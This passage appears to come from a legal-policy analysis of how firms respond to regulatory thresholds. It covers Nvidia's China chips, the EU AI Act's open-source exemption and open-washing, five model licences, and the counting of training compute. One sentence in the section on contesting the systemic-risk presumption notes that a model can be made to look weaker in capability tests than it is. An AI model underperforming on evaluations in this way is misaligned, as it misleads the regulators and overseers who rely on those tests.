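Nvidia's conduct can be read more generously. Governments publish exact limits so that companies can tell what they may sell, and a company that designs a product to stay under the limit is doing what the rule encourages. Nine days after her warning, Raimondo said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", since most of them would serve commercial purposes. Her department had deliberately left weaker chips unrestricted, partly because sales to China pay for American research. On this view, the H800 shows that officials drafted the 2022 rule badly, and the H20 shows that the 2023 rule mostly worked, because it kept powerful training chips out of legal trade.

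This reading is persuasive for the H20, which gave buyers much less of what the government had decided to withhold. It is weaker for the H800, because Chinese developers could still use that chip to train advanced models, which the government was trying to limit. Nvidia's engineers understood this as well as anyone, but the company had no duty to tell the government that it had set the limit in the wrong place, and a competitor such as AMD could have made the same product.

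The public got nothing in return for Ford's lower duty, because nobody would ever sit in the seats it added. The trade court could approve the design only by ignoring the vans' intended use. Most AI cases will probably fall between the two chips and the van. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold has reduced the quantity the law measures, as Nvidia did with the H20, while a vendor that only rewrites the description of its hiring software has changed less than Ford did.

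The stakes for these companies were also unusually high. Before the October 2023 rule, China accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips, and Nvidia could lose that whole market for any chip over the limit. Ford faced a duty ten times as high on every van. An AI developer that crosses the EU's 10^25 threshold can still sell its model in Europe after paying for the additional testing and paperwork, so it has much less reason to redesign its product, unless the requirements delay the launch or it has little revenue to cover them.

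## The open-source exemption and open-washing

A developer that wants the EU's open-source exemption may only have to replace one text file, the licence it publishes with the model's weights, whereas Nvidia needed engineers to slow down the A100's links. But the developer would give up some control over the model. An open-source licence wouldn't let it charge large customers or keep a competitor from using the model, as its old terms perhaps did. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much work the exemption saves and how much control the Commission lets a developer keep.

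### Systems under Article 2(12)

Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless their provider places them on the market as high-risk, or they fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the disclosure rules in Article 50. The disclosure rules require chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a form software can detect.

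This exemption is much broader on paper than the one for models, but its exceptions remove most of the benefit because they cover the systems with substantial duties. An open-source CV-sorting tool is high-risk, so its licence doesn't exempt it. An open-source chatbot must still identify itself as AI. A program that predicts how much bread a supermarket will sell is exempt if it is open source, but a proprietary version would have almost no duties under the Act either.

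The licence might matter more for systems that have a use on the Act's sensitive list but that the provider considers to pose no significant risk. The provider must normally document that assessment and register the system. On a literal reading of Article 2(12), an open-source provider can skip both steps, since it has not placed the system on the market as high-risk. This would save little work, but authorities would lose the record of which providers had made this assessment. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

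### What the model exemption lifts

The amended AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from three duties but not the rest (Articles 53(2) and 54(6), as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
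| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperation with the Commission | Applies | Applies |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Not required | Applies |

The documentation for the authorities covers the model's architecture, training, testing and data, and the computing power and energy used. The documentation for other firms explains the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and how to build it into a product.

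The conditions for the exemption cancel much of this saving. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The European Commission expects this information to cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to integrate it into a system, which is most of what the second document would have contained. The developer does avoid a formal account of its training process, test results, data sources and energy use, which it would otherwise have to keep up to date and hand over on request. A foreign developer also need not appoint someone in the EU to answer for it.

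For a laboratory that keeps good records, this probably amounts to a few weeks of staff time, which is unlikely to change a decision about a model that cost millions to train. A university group or a small start-up outside Europe gains relatively more, because it may have no lawyer or European office. Some developers may also value the secrecy more than the time. Spanish firms kept their revenue below €6 million mainly because of what inspectors might find, and a developer that doesn't want to disclose exactly where its training data came from has a similar reason to seek the exemption. However, the exemption protects that secrecy only partly, because the developer must still publish the data summary and answer the Commission's questions.

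### The three conditions

Section 4 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains who qualifies for the exemption, with conditions on the licence, payment and what the developer publishes. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and does not appear to have revised them.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a limit to non-commercial or research use, a ban on redistribution, a restriction that starts above a certain number of users, and a requirement to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. The developer may require credit, and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms.

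The Commission also allows the licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restrictions are specific, safety-oriented and proportionate, and do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on designing biological weapons would surely qualify, but terms such as a ban on "harmful content", which many AI licences contain, are harder to judge.

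The condition on payment rules out more than selling the weights. The Commission also considers a model monetised if its developer gives it to academics but charges companies, if users have to buy support before it will work, or if it is available only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded website. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. This could cover the common practice of asking for personal details before a download. Meta, for example, has asked people who download its Llama models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, for their name, date of birth, country and employer. Meta could argue that the form is a security check, which the guidelines permit if it does not unfairly discriminate, and this argument would be stronger if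 Meta did nothing else with the data.

Optional paid services are acceptable if the model works without them. The Commission's examples include plug-ins, update systems and premium versions of the model with advanced features. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

Publication is the easiest condition to meet. The published information must be clear and specific enough for people to use and modify the model, but the developer does not have to publish any training data or training code.

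A developer that misjudges one of these conditions is unlikely to be fined immediately. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. A firm with a doubtful licence can therefore claim the exemption, wait for questions and change the licence if the Commission objects. The first consequence of misjudging may be having to write the documents that the exemption would have spared it.

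### Five licences

A model with downloadable weights may still fail the test, as the terms of several well-known releases show. The results below come from comparing each licence with the guidelines and are not official rulings.

| Model | Licence | Decisive terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Llama 4 Community License | Separate permission above 700 million monthly users; no rights for individuals and companies based in the EU | Fails |
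| Gemma 3 (Google, March 2025) | Gemma Terms of Use | Long list of prohibited uses; Google may restrict use that it believes breaks the terms | Probably fails |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | Modified MIT licence | Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" | Probably passes |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, November 2024 version) | Mistral Research License | Research use only; commercial use needs another licence | Fails |
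| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Credit and notices only | Passes |

Meta's user limit matches the Commission's third example almost exactly. It affects only a handful of companies, such as Google and Apple, but the guidelines contain no exception for restrictions that most users will never encounter. The EU clause violates the exemption's conditions more directly. Meta withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from anyone based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that other companies build with them. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so the clause covers them all.

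Meta introduced that clause in 2024, when it blamed unpredictable European regulation for keeping its multimodal models out of the EU. Its main dispute at the time was with data-protection authorities, so the clause is weak evidence of how firms will respond to the AI Act. Still, it shows that a company facing European rules can withhold a product instead of fitting it to an exemption. It also suggests that qualifying for the open-source exemption was not a priority for Meta.

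Google's terms for Gemma 3 are a closer case. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions, and some of Google's prohibitions, such as the one on helping people commit crimes, look narrow enough. Others, including a general ban on sexually explicit content with exceptions for educational or artistic purposes, are harder to describe as measures against a significant public risk. Google also reserves the right to restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, and requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same prohibitions on the next user. But under the Commission's guidelines, a licence should guarantee that the developer won't use its intellectual property to restrict use. In 2026 Google reportedly released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, which would avoid these problems.

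Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, uses the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently show the model's name in the product. The Commission rejects restrictions triggered by the number of users but accepts requirements to give credit. The condition could be read as either, but it fits better as a credit requirement because the large company needs no further permission and pays nothing.

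Mistral Large 2's research-only licence does not qualify for the exemption because it forbids commercial use and requires commercial users to get a separate licence from Mistral, a form of dual licensing that the Commission treats as monetisation. A year later, Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which has no such limits. But Mistral had used Apache 2.0 for smaller models since 2023, so the change for its largest model may have had nothing to do with the Act.

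The dates weaken any inference from these cases. Four of the five licences appeared before the Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, so their drafters could not have known exactly which licences would qualify. Mistral's move to Apache 2.0 and Google's reported one both came afterwards, as one would expect if the exemption mattered or if the two companies were losing users to Chinese competitors with MIT and Apache licences.

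Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon published those of its Ergo model in December. Whether either model qualifies for the exemption depends on its training compute as well as its licence, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't qualify under any licence.

### Open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a model as open source while withholding components or rights that openness requires. Researchers had documented it before the exemption took effect. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers called open. They graded each system as open, partly open or closed on 14 aspects, including the training data, weights, code, scientific documentation, licence and means of access.

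Many systems turned out to be open in their weights at best. Their makers withheld information about the data used for training and for fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to tasks such as conversation. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also described "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model as open in a blog post, with a table of test scores that resembles a scientific result, but never publishes a paper that reviewers could check. Meta called Llama 2 "open source" in this way, and much of the press repeated the description.

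While the Act was still in draft, they predicted that the exemption would make open-source status highly attractive to generative AI developers. They argued that if the test rested on the licence alone, a company could put its least informative component, the weights, under an approved licence and receive the benefits. They compared this with fair-trade coffee, where multinationals joined a movement that small growers had built and then weakened its standards. They also expected companies to lobby the AI Office over what counts as open.

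The Commission's guidelines suggest that this warning was about half right. They are strict about the licence, and their examples exclude the terms on which Meta released the models that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised most. But on training data and code, they require only the summary that every developer must provide. As the warning predicted, a company can still publish the weights under Apache 2.0 with a description of the architecture and instructions for use, keep everything else private apart from that summary, and qualify for the exemption as open source.

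The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, continues Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's grading system. One of its 14 criteria is whether licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, cover the whole project, including the data and training code. Others concern data, code, papers and documentation, so a model with a restrictive licence can still score fairly well. In July 2025 the Index placed Mistral Large 2, which nobody may use commercially without Mistral's permission, above Kimi K2, which almost anyone may use for anything. Gemma 3 came below both, and Llama 4 lower still.

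The European Open Source AI Index rewards a developer for letting outsiders understand how it made a model, while the Commission is mainly concerned with what outsiders may do with the model. YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo, all from universities, public institutions or non-profits, led the Index's ranking in August 2026. Mistral Large 3's licence meets the Commission's conditions in full, but the Index headlined its December 2025 review of the model "lightweight on openness".

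Some open-washing is unrelated to the exemption. In 2025 the Swiss company Proton launched its Lumo assistant and advertised the code as fully open source. Dingemanse (2025) pointed out that Proton didn't say which models it had built Lumo on, and the Index called it the least open of the "open" assistants. Lumo is a hosted chatbot, and Article 50 applies to chatbots whatever their licence, so the claim was useful for advertising to people who care about privacy but couldn't exempt Lumo from that article.

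### The Open Source Initiative's definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition of open-source AI. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises it as requiring the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open-source terms. A developer may keep the data private, for instance because it contains medical records, but must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

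The consultancy inno3's *Open source and AI* calls the Act's version of open source minimalist, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. That is right about data and code, for which the OSI requires much more. The Act is also looser about use. The OSI's definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, so a licence that bans even a few dangerous uses does not qualify, but the Commission may accept it.

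The Act is stricter than the OSI about charging money. Companies have always been allowed to sell open-source software, so a developer that sold a fully documented model, with all its code and data, would satisfy the OSI's definition but lose the EU exemption. A model can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, which makes it harder to prove that a company is open-washing when it tells customers its model is "open source."

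Both definitions have had critics who wanted them to require more. On the OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread started by juliaferraioli, argued that the definition should require the data itself. One contributor, citing Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's work, warned that any single definition gives corporate lobbyists a single target, and recommended grading openness by degrees. Regulators would find that difficult to apply, because they would have to set a minimum grade to decide who must provide a document, and companies would then aim for that minimum.

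OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British open-technology organisation, concludes that the OSI's definition did not gain support and that people increasingly speak of "open weight" models instead. This change may reduce open-washing in advertising, since "open weight" is usually accurate. It does not affect which models qualify for the exemption, because that depends on the rights in the licence.

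### What developers write on Hugging Face

If developers were rearranging their releases around the Act, some might mention it where they publish their models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face for such references. It covered every public repository created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. These included about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces" (small applications and demonstrations). The search covered the repository cards (the pages that describe each item), discussions between users and owners, and the short messages that developers attach to changes.

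They searched for "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", the Act's official number and the abbreviation "AIA". Most of the 1,764 records they discarded as irrelevant or not in English came from "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. Two people classified every match independently, agreed on 96% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards (0.033%) explicitly mentioned the Act in a relevant way. For models alone, it was 1,012 of about 2 million (0.05%). Another 41 discussions and 132 change messages also mentioned it. About 1,130 of the 1,394 cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, typically declaring that the model complied or that its users would have to.

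Only nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote three of them. One owner wrote that a release was uncertified because no authority existed to certify it. Another concluded from the Act's definitions that the duties for general-purpose models did not cover the release. A third argued that the model was not general-purpose because its training compute was below 10^23 FLOP. That owner treated the Commission's indicative figure as a threshold in the Act, which sets no compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. None of the three relied expressly on the open-source exemption.

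In one discussion, the owners of the Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 image generators, which the British company Stability AI developed, explained that they had officially deprecated, or retired, both models. They said they wanted to tidy up their range of models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026".

The explanation leaves unclear which duty prompted the withdrawal. Stability AI released both models in late 2022, and the European Commission says developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the model duties. The deadlines for marking artificial images fit the timing better, since they fell in August 2026 for new systems and December 2026 for those already on the market. If marking was the reason, an open-source licence would not have helped, because the exemption in Article 2(12)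 does not cover the marking duty in Article 50. The owners gave up two old models that the company had already replaced, so they lost little by leaving the market. A firm can respond to a rule by withdrawing a product, and a study that looked only for firms moving into exemptions would miss that response.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that many developers may stay silent because they believe the open-source exemption covers them, but they have no direct evidence for this. They also doubt that such a belief would often be correct. Earlier research they cite found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declare a machine-readable licence. A model without any licence can't qualify, because nobody has permission to modify or redistribute it.

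A simpler explanation for much of the silence is that most of these developers have no obligations under the AI Act. A large share of the models on the site are small or are lightly adapted copies of someone else's, and a person who adapts a model using less than a third of its original training compute doesn't normally become a provider. For example, a student who adapts a model to classify film reviews has no reason to mention the Act.

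The study therefore can't measure how often developers use the exemption or how often they change a licence to get it. It covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether licences became more permissive after August 2025. It leaves out private repositories and those that require users to accept terms before access, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that some owners may restrict access in order to comply with the Act. It also misses developers who don't mention the law. A company that switches from a research-only licence to Apache 2.0 because its lawyers recommend the exemption has no reason to explain this on a model card. Finding nine claims in 4.2 million cards shows only that developers seldom claim the exemption in public.

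### Would firms open their models anyway?

The main rival explanation for permissive releases is that they are good business. An open model attracts outside developers, who find faults, write tools for it and get used to it. It can also weaken a competitor that charges for something similar. Little-known firms can win users this way more cheaply than by advertising. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, based on interviews with the developers of 14 open language models, reports a mix of social, economic and technical motives, including wider access, open science and better support for neglected languages.

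The history fits this explanation, since companies evidently valued the open-source label before it came with an exemption. The Index dates open-washing of language models to BERT, which Google marketed as open source in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Meta made its open-source claims for Llama 2 in July 2023, before the EU had agreed on rules for general-purpose models.

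The licences support this too. A developer that opened its model mainly for the exemption would make sure its licence qualified, and Meta's doesn't. Meta released the weights, the part competitors could use most easily, but kept clauses that stopped its largest competitors from using them freely. That makes sense as commercial strategy but is a poor way to get the exemption.

The exemption saves a developer the cost of two documents, which is small next to the revenue, safety and competition concerns involved in deciding whether to publish the weights. Once a developer has decided to publish, the choice of licence is often close, and the saving might decide it. A start-up choosing between Apache 2.0 and a home-made licence with a vague list of prohibited uses loses almost nothing by choosing Apache. The exemption probably has most influence on small developers that would have published their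 weights anyway, and it moves them towards clearer and more generous licences, as the legislators wanted.

Openness may soon bring larger rewards than the exemption. In June 2026 the Commission published an Open Source Strategy as part of a package on technological sovereignty. Muto (2026) writes in *The EU Open Source Policy* that the strategy puts open source at the centre of European policy. If public bodies begin to prefer open-source suppliers, the label will be worth far more to developers than an exemption from documentation requirements. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) already lists influence over policymakers and regulators among the aims of open-washing. The argument over what counts as open would then move from the AI Office to thousands of purchasing departments, few of which have staff who can interpret a model licence.

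### An open base model and a paid stronger one

Many companies release some models openly and keep others closed. Google publishes Gemma and sells access to Gemini, and Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models while keeping some of the strongest for paying customers. A company could use the same arrangement to get the exemption. The Commission's guidelines seem to permit this, since they list premium versions with advanced features among the acceptable paid extras.

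Suppose a company trains a small model and a larger one in separate runs, both below 10^25 FLOP. It publishes the small model under Apache 2.0 and sells the larger one through its own website. The small model is exempt, but the company has to write full documentation for the larger one because nobody can download its weights. Since the company already has to hire staff, collect records and, if it is foreign, appoint an EU representative for the larger model, leaving out the documents for the small one saves very little. The exemption is therefore worth more to a developer that openly releases all its models than to one that releases only some of them.

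The position is less clear if both versions come from one training run. A company might publish the model after the main stage of training, when it can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, and sell a version that it has trained further. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so the company could argue that it has one open-source model and that the paid version is merely a premium edition. The wording of Article 53(2) weighs against this argument, because it requires the parameters to be public, and those of the paid version are not. But the guidelines do not explicitly say that the exemption stops at the version people can download.

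The Commission also sets no minimum quality for the open version, which only has to work without paid services. A weak model under a fully compliant licence would qualify. Releasing one would not exempt the company's paid products, so there would be little point in doing it to avoid the Act's duties. It would make more sense as a way to appear in a procurement list or a press release as a developer of open-source AI.

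## Training compute thresholds

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP cannot qualify for an exemption through its licence, so a large developer has more to gain from a low operation count than from a permissive licence. Developers count the operations themselves, as French employers counted their own staff, and the result can depend on which computations the rules require them to include.

### What goes into the total

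The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 threshold, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Most of that total usually comes from pretraining, the long first run in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning also counts, as does reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, but the general rule covers it because this training updates the model's parameters and makes the model more capable.

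Synthetic data is data that a model has generated for use in training. The compute used to generate it counts toward the threshold if the data are not publicly accessible, even for data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

The Commission lets developers leave out the compute they use for testing a model, for failed experiments that only taught their staff something, for generating synthetic data that anyone can download, and for auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The most valuable exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the other model.

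Suppose the hypothetical company with a compute budget of 1.2 × 10^25 operations uses 7 × 10^24 for pretraining, 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning.

| What the company counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 | No, exactly on the line |
| All three, as the guidelines require | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
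| All three, but a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute trained reward models | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All three, but the company publishes its synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^25 | No, exactly on the line |

The presumption of systemic risk starts above 10^25, so a total of exactly 10^25 doesn't trigger it. The last row describes a real option for a company that would rather share its data than notify the Commission. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the total because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public material. That reason doesn't apply to data the developer made itself, but the wording makes no exception for such data. Competitors and university researchers would get the data for free, which makes this one of the more defensible forms of avoidance.

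Developers can calculate the total in any reasonable way, and the annex describes two. One multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 11.7 trillion tokens comes to 7 × 10^24, the pretraining figure in the example. The other multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

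The share of peak speed at which chips run during training is often a guess. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. Assuming the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, training used 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just above the threshold for general-purpose models. At 45%, the total would be just below it.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 0.95 × 10^25 when the true total is 1.2 × 10^25. It may not report less than a total it knows, but if two sound methods give different estimates, it has a reason to prefer the lower one, and an official would struggle to show that it had chosen in bad faith.

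Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts and monitor it for as long as the model exists. If the company released its model after 9 × 10^24 operations and added the reinforcement learning a year later, it would have to notify the Commission at that point. However, a recital to the Act describes cumulative compute as the compute used to improve the model "prior to deployment", so the company could argue that later training doesn't count. Many developers keep training a model after its release, so this question is likely to come up.

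California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data. If the company multiplied each part of its compute budget by ten, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations with the synthetic data and exactly 10^26 without it, so whether the state's frontier duties applied would depend on a question the statute leaves open. The statute's list of what the total includes may not be complete, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to count everything.

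### Starting from someone else's model

A company that adapts another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because a larger model needs more compute to learn the same amount of new data. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. A company above the limit has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

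A third of a very large model's training compute is a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further and stay below the limit, but a new model trained with that much compute would fall in the Act's top class. The Commission reasons that the original developer can foresee how modifications below a third will affect the model's risks. That is plausible when a bank teaches the model its product names, but much less so when a company uses more compute than most developers have ever used on a whole model.

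Another gap appears when the original model is below the threshold. Suppose one developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The finished model has used 1.19 × 10^25, but the first developer stayed below the threshold and the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so on a literal reading neither has any systemic-risk duties. If the second company had added 3.1 × 10^24, just over a third, it would have become a provider, and the annex would have required it to include the compute used for the original model, for a total of 1.21 × 10^25.

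Two firms working together could try to divide a training run this way. Under the guidelines, work done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, and control over the weights is an important sign of who is really doing the modifying. An official would have to investigate how the two firms are related to establish this, as someone would have had to do with S-Line's trucking subsidiaries in Japan. The one-third figure is also only indicative. The test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, so staying at 32% does not guarantee an exemption. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach a third.

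SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning instead. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

### Contesting the presumption

A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It must provide evidence, such as achieved or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to include the model's size, data and training techniques. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safety measures have made a powerful model harmless, because the Commission regards such measures as part of complying with the duties. If the argument succeeds, the company must notify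 again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

This argument gets easier to make each year, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly forty times the hypothetical company's total. Instead of complying indefinitely or training a smaller model, a company in that position can train the model it wants, comply for a few months and ask to be released. If the Commission grants such requests readily, few developers will have much reason to stay below the threshold. However, a developer can make a model look weaker in capability tests than it is, so the Commission can't assume the results are accurate.

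### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data, the model's capabilities and how many business users it has. The provider must comply as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision, and must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. A provider that crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission is worse off, because its duties run from the day it crossed and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify.

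A developer that truthfully reports 0.96 × 10^25 therefore risks little. If the Commission designates its model, the developer starts complying later than it otherwise would have and faces no penalty for the time before. The threat of designation matters mainly to developers who expect it to come quickly and at a bad moment, such as just before a launch. The Commission took almost eight months to designate the iPad's operating system under the Digital Markets Act.

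The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the training compute threshold by early December 2026. The AI Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually become public. The Commission did designate ChatGPT on 31 August, along with Reddit and Roblox, but under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Designation under that law depends on the number of users, regardless of how a model was trained.

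The first enforcement test of the AI Act, in October, concerned incidents at laboratories rather than training compute, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission can still examine models below the compute threshold, since it can now evaluate models before their release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It could base a designation on its own tests, regardless of the developer's compute figure.

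### Getting more capability from less counted compute

Compute thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that weaken this link. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the paper while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 still required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

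| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed fix | EU position since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Performance up about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original compute | Counts in full for the same developer; a third for anyone else |
| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times when counting | Training the original model doesn't count; generating private data from it does |
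| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less training compute | Allow for that saving when counting | Compute behind the original weights counts; the saving doesn't |
| Heavier use of compute when answering | 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer replaces about 100 times as much training | Include it when calculating thresholds | Doesn't count |

The executive order left a fine-tuning gap because it didn't say whether later training counted toward the threshold. A developer with a model below the threshold could have kept improving it through fine-tuning without reporting, while a developer that trained an equally large model from scratch would have had to report. The EU and California have both closed this gap for a developer's own models, which goes further than Pistillo and Villalobos asked.

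Model reuse includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. The proposed fix would multiply the counted compute of a model trained this way by up to ten. At the maximum multiplier, a distilled model that took 1.5 × 10^24 operations would count as 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Six months later, the Commission instead told developers to leave out the compute used to train the parent model. That makes sense if the parent is a regulated model, since its developer has already assessed the risks, but it is harder to justify if the company never puts the parent on the market and sells only the distilled version.

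Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and then continuing to train it. The estimated compute savings over training from scratch range from 20% to 76%, which is too wide a range to write into a statute. A run of 9 × 10^24 operations would be equivalent to 1.1 × 10^25 operations from scratch at 20% savings, and to 3.75 × 10^25 at 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and ask for more research.

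The last technique moves compute from training to inference, the running of a finished model. A developer can let a smaller model reason for longer, or have it try a question many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Few customers would pay for that much compute on everyday questions, so the technique can't make a small model equal to a large one for general use. It works for a small number of valuable problems, which may include the dangerous ones that legislators had in mind.

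Commercial demand is pushing developers this way regardless of the law. The industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A law that counts only training compute will therefore miss a growing share of what makes models capable, even if no developer tries to avoid it.

### Stricter accounting

Legislators could also write better rules for counting compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles. The first is to count all the compute and money a developer spends on a project, including abandoned branches and the training of any model used for distillation. The second exempts open resources the developer got free from others, since their compute is often impossible to trace and anyone could use them. The third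 exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from the data, so that taking precautions doesn't push a developer over the threshold.

The fourth principle lets developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available. The fifth requires them to write an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. The sixth sets separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either one triggers the duties. The cost threshold would catch developers who replace machine-written data, which takes a lot of compute, with data from paid human writers, which takes none. The seventh requires governments to revise the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

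Casper and colleagues illustrate the first principle with the V3 model, for which DeepSeek reported a cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's development. DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the cost of developing the model. The European Commission allows developers to leave out much the same things when they count compute under the EU's rules.

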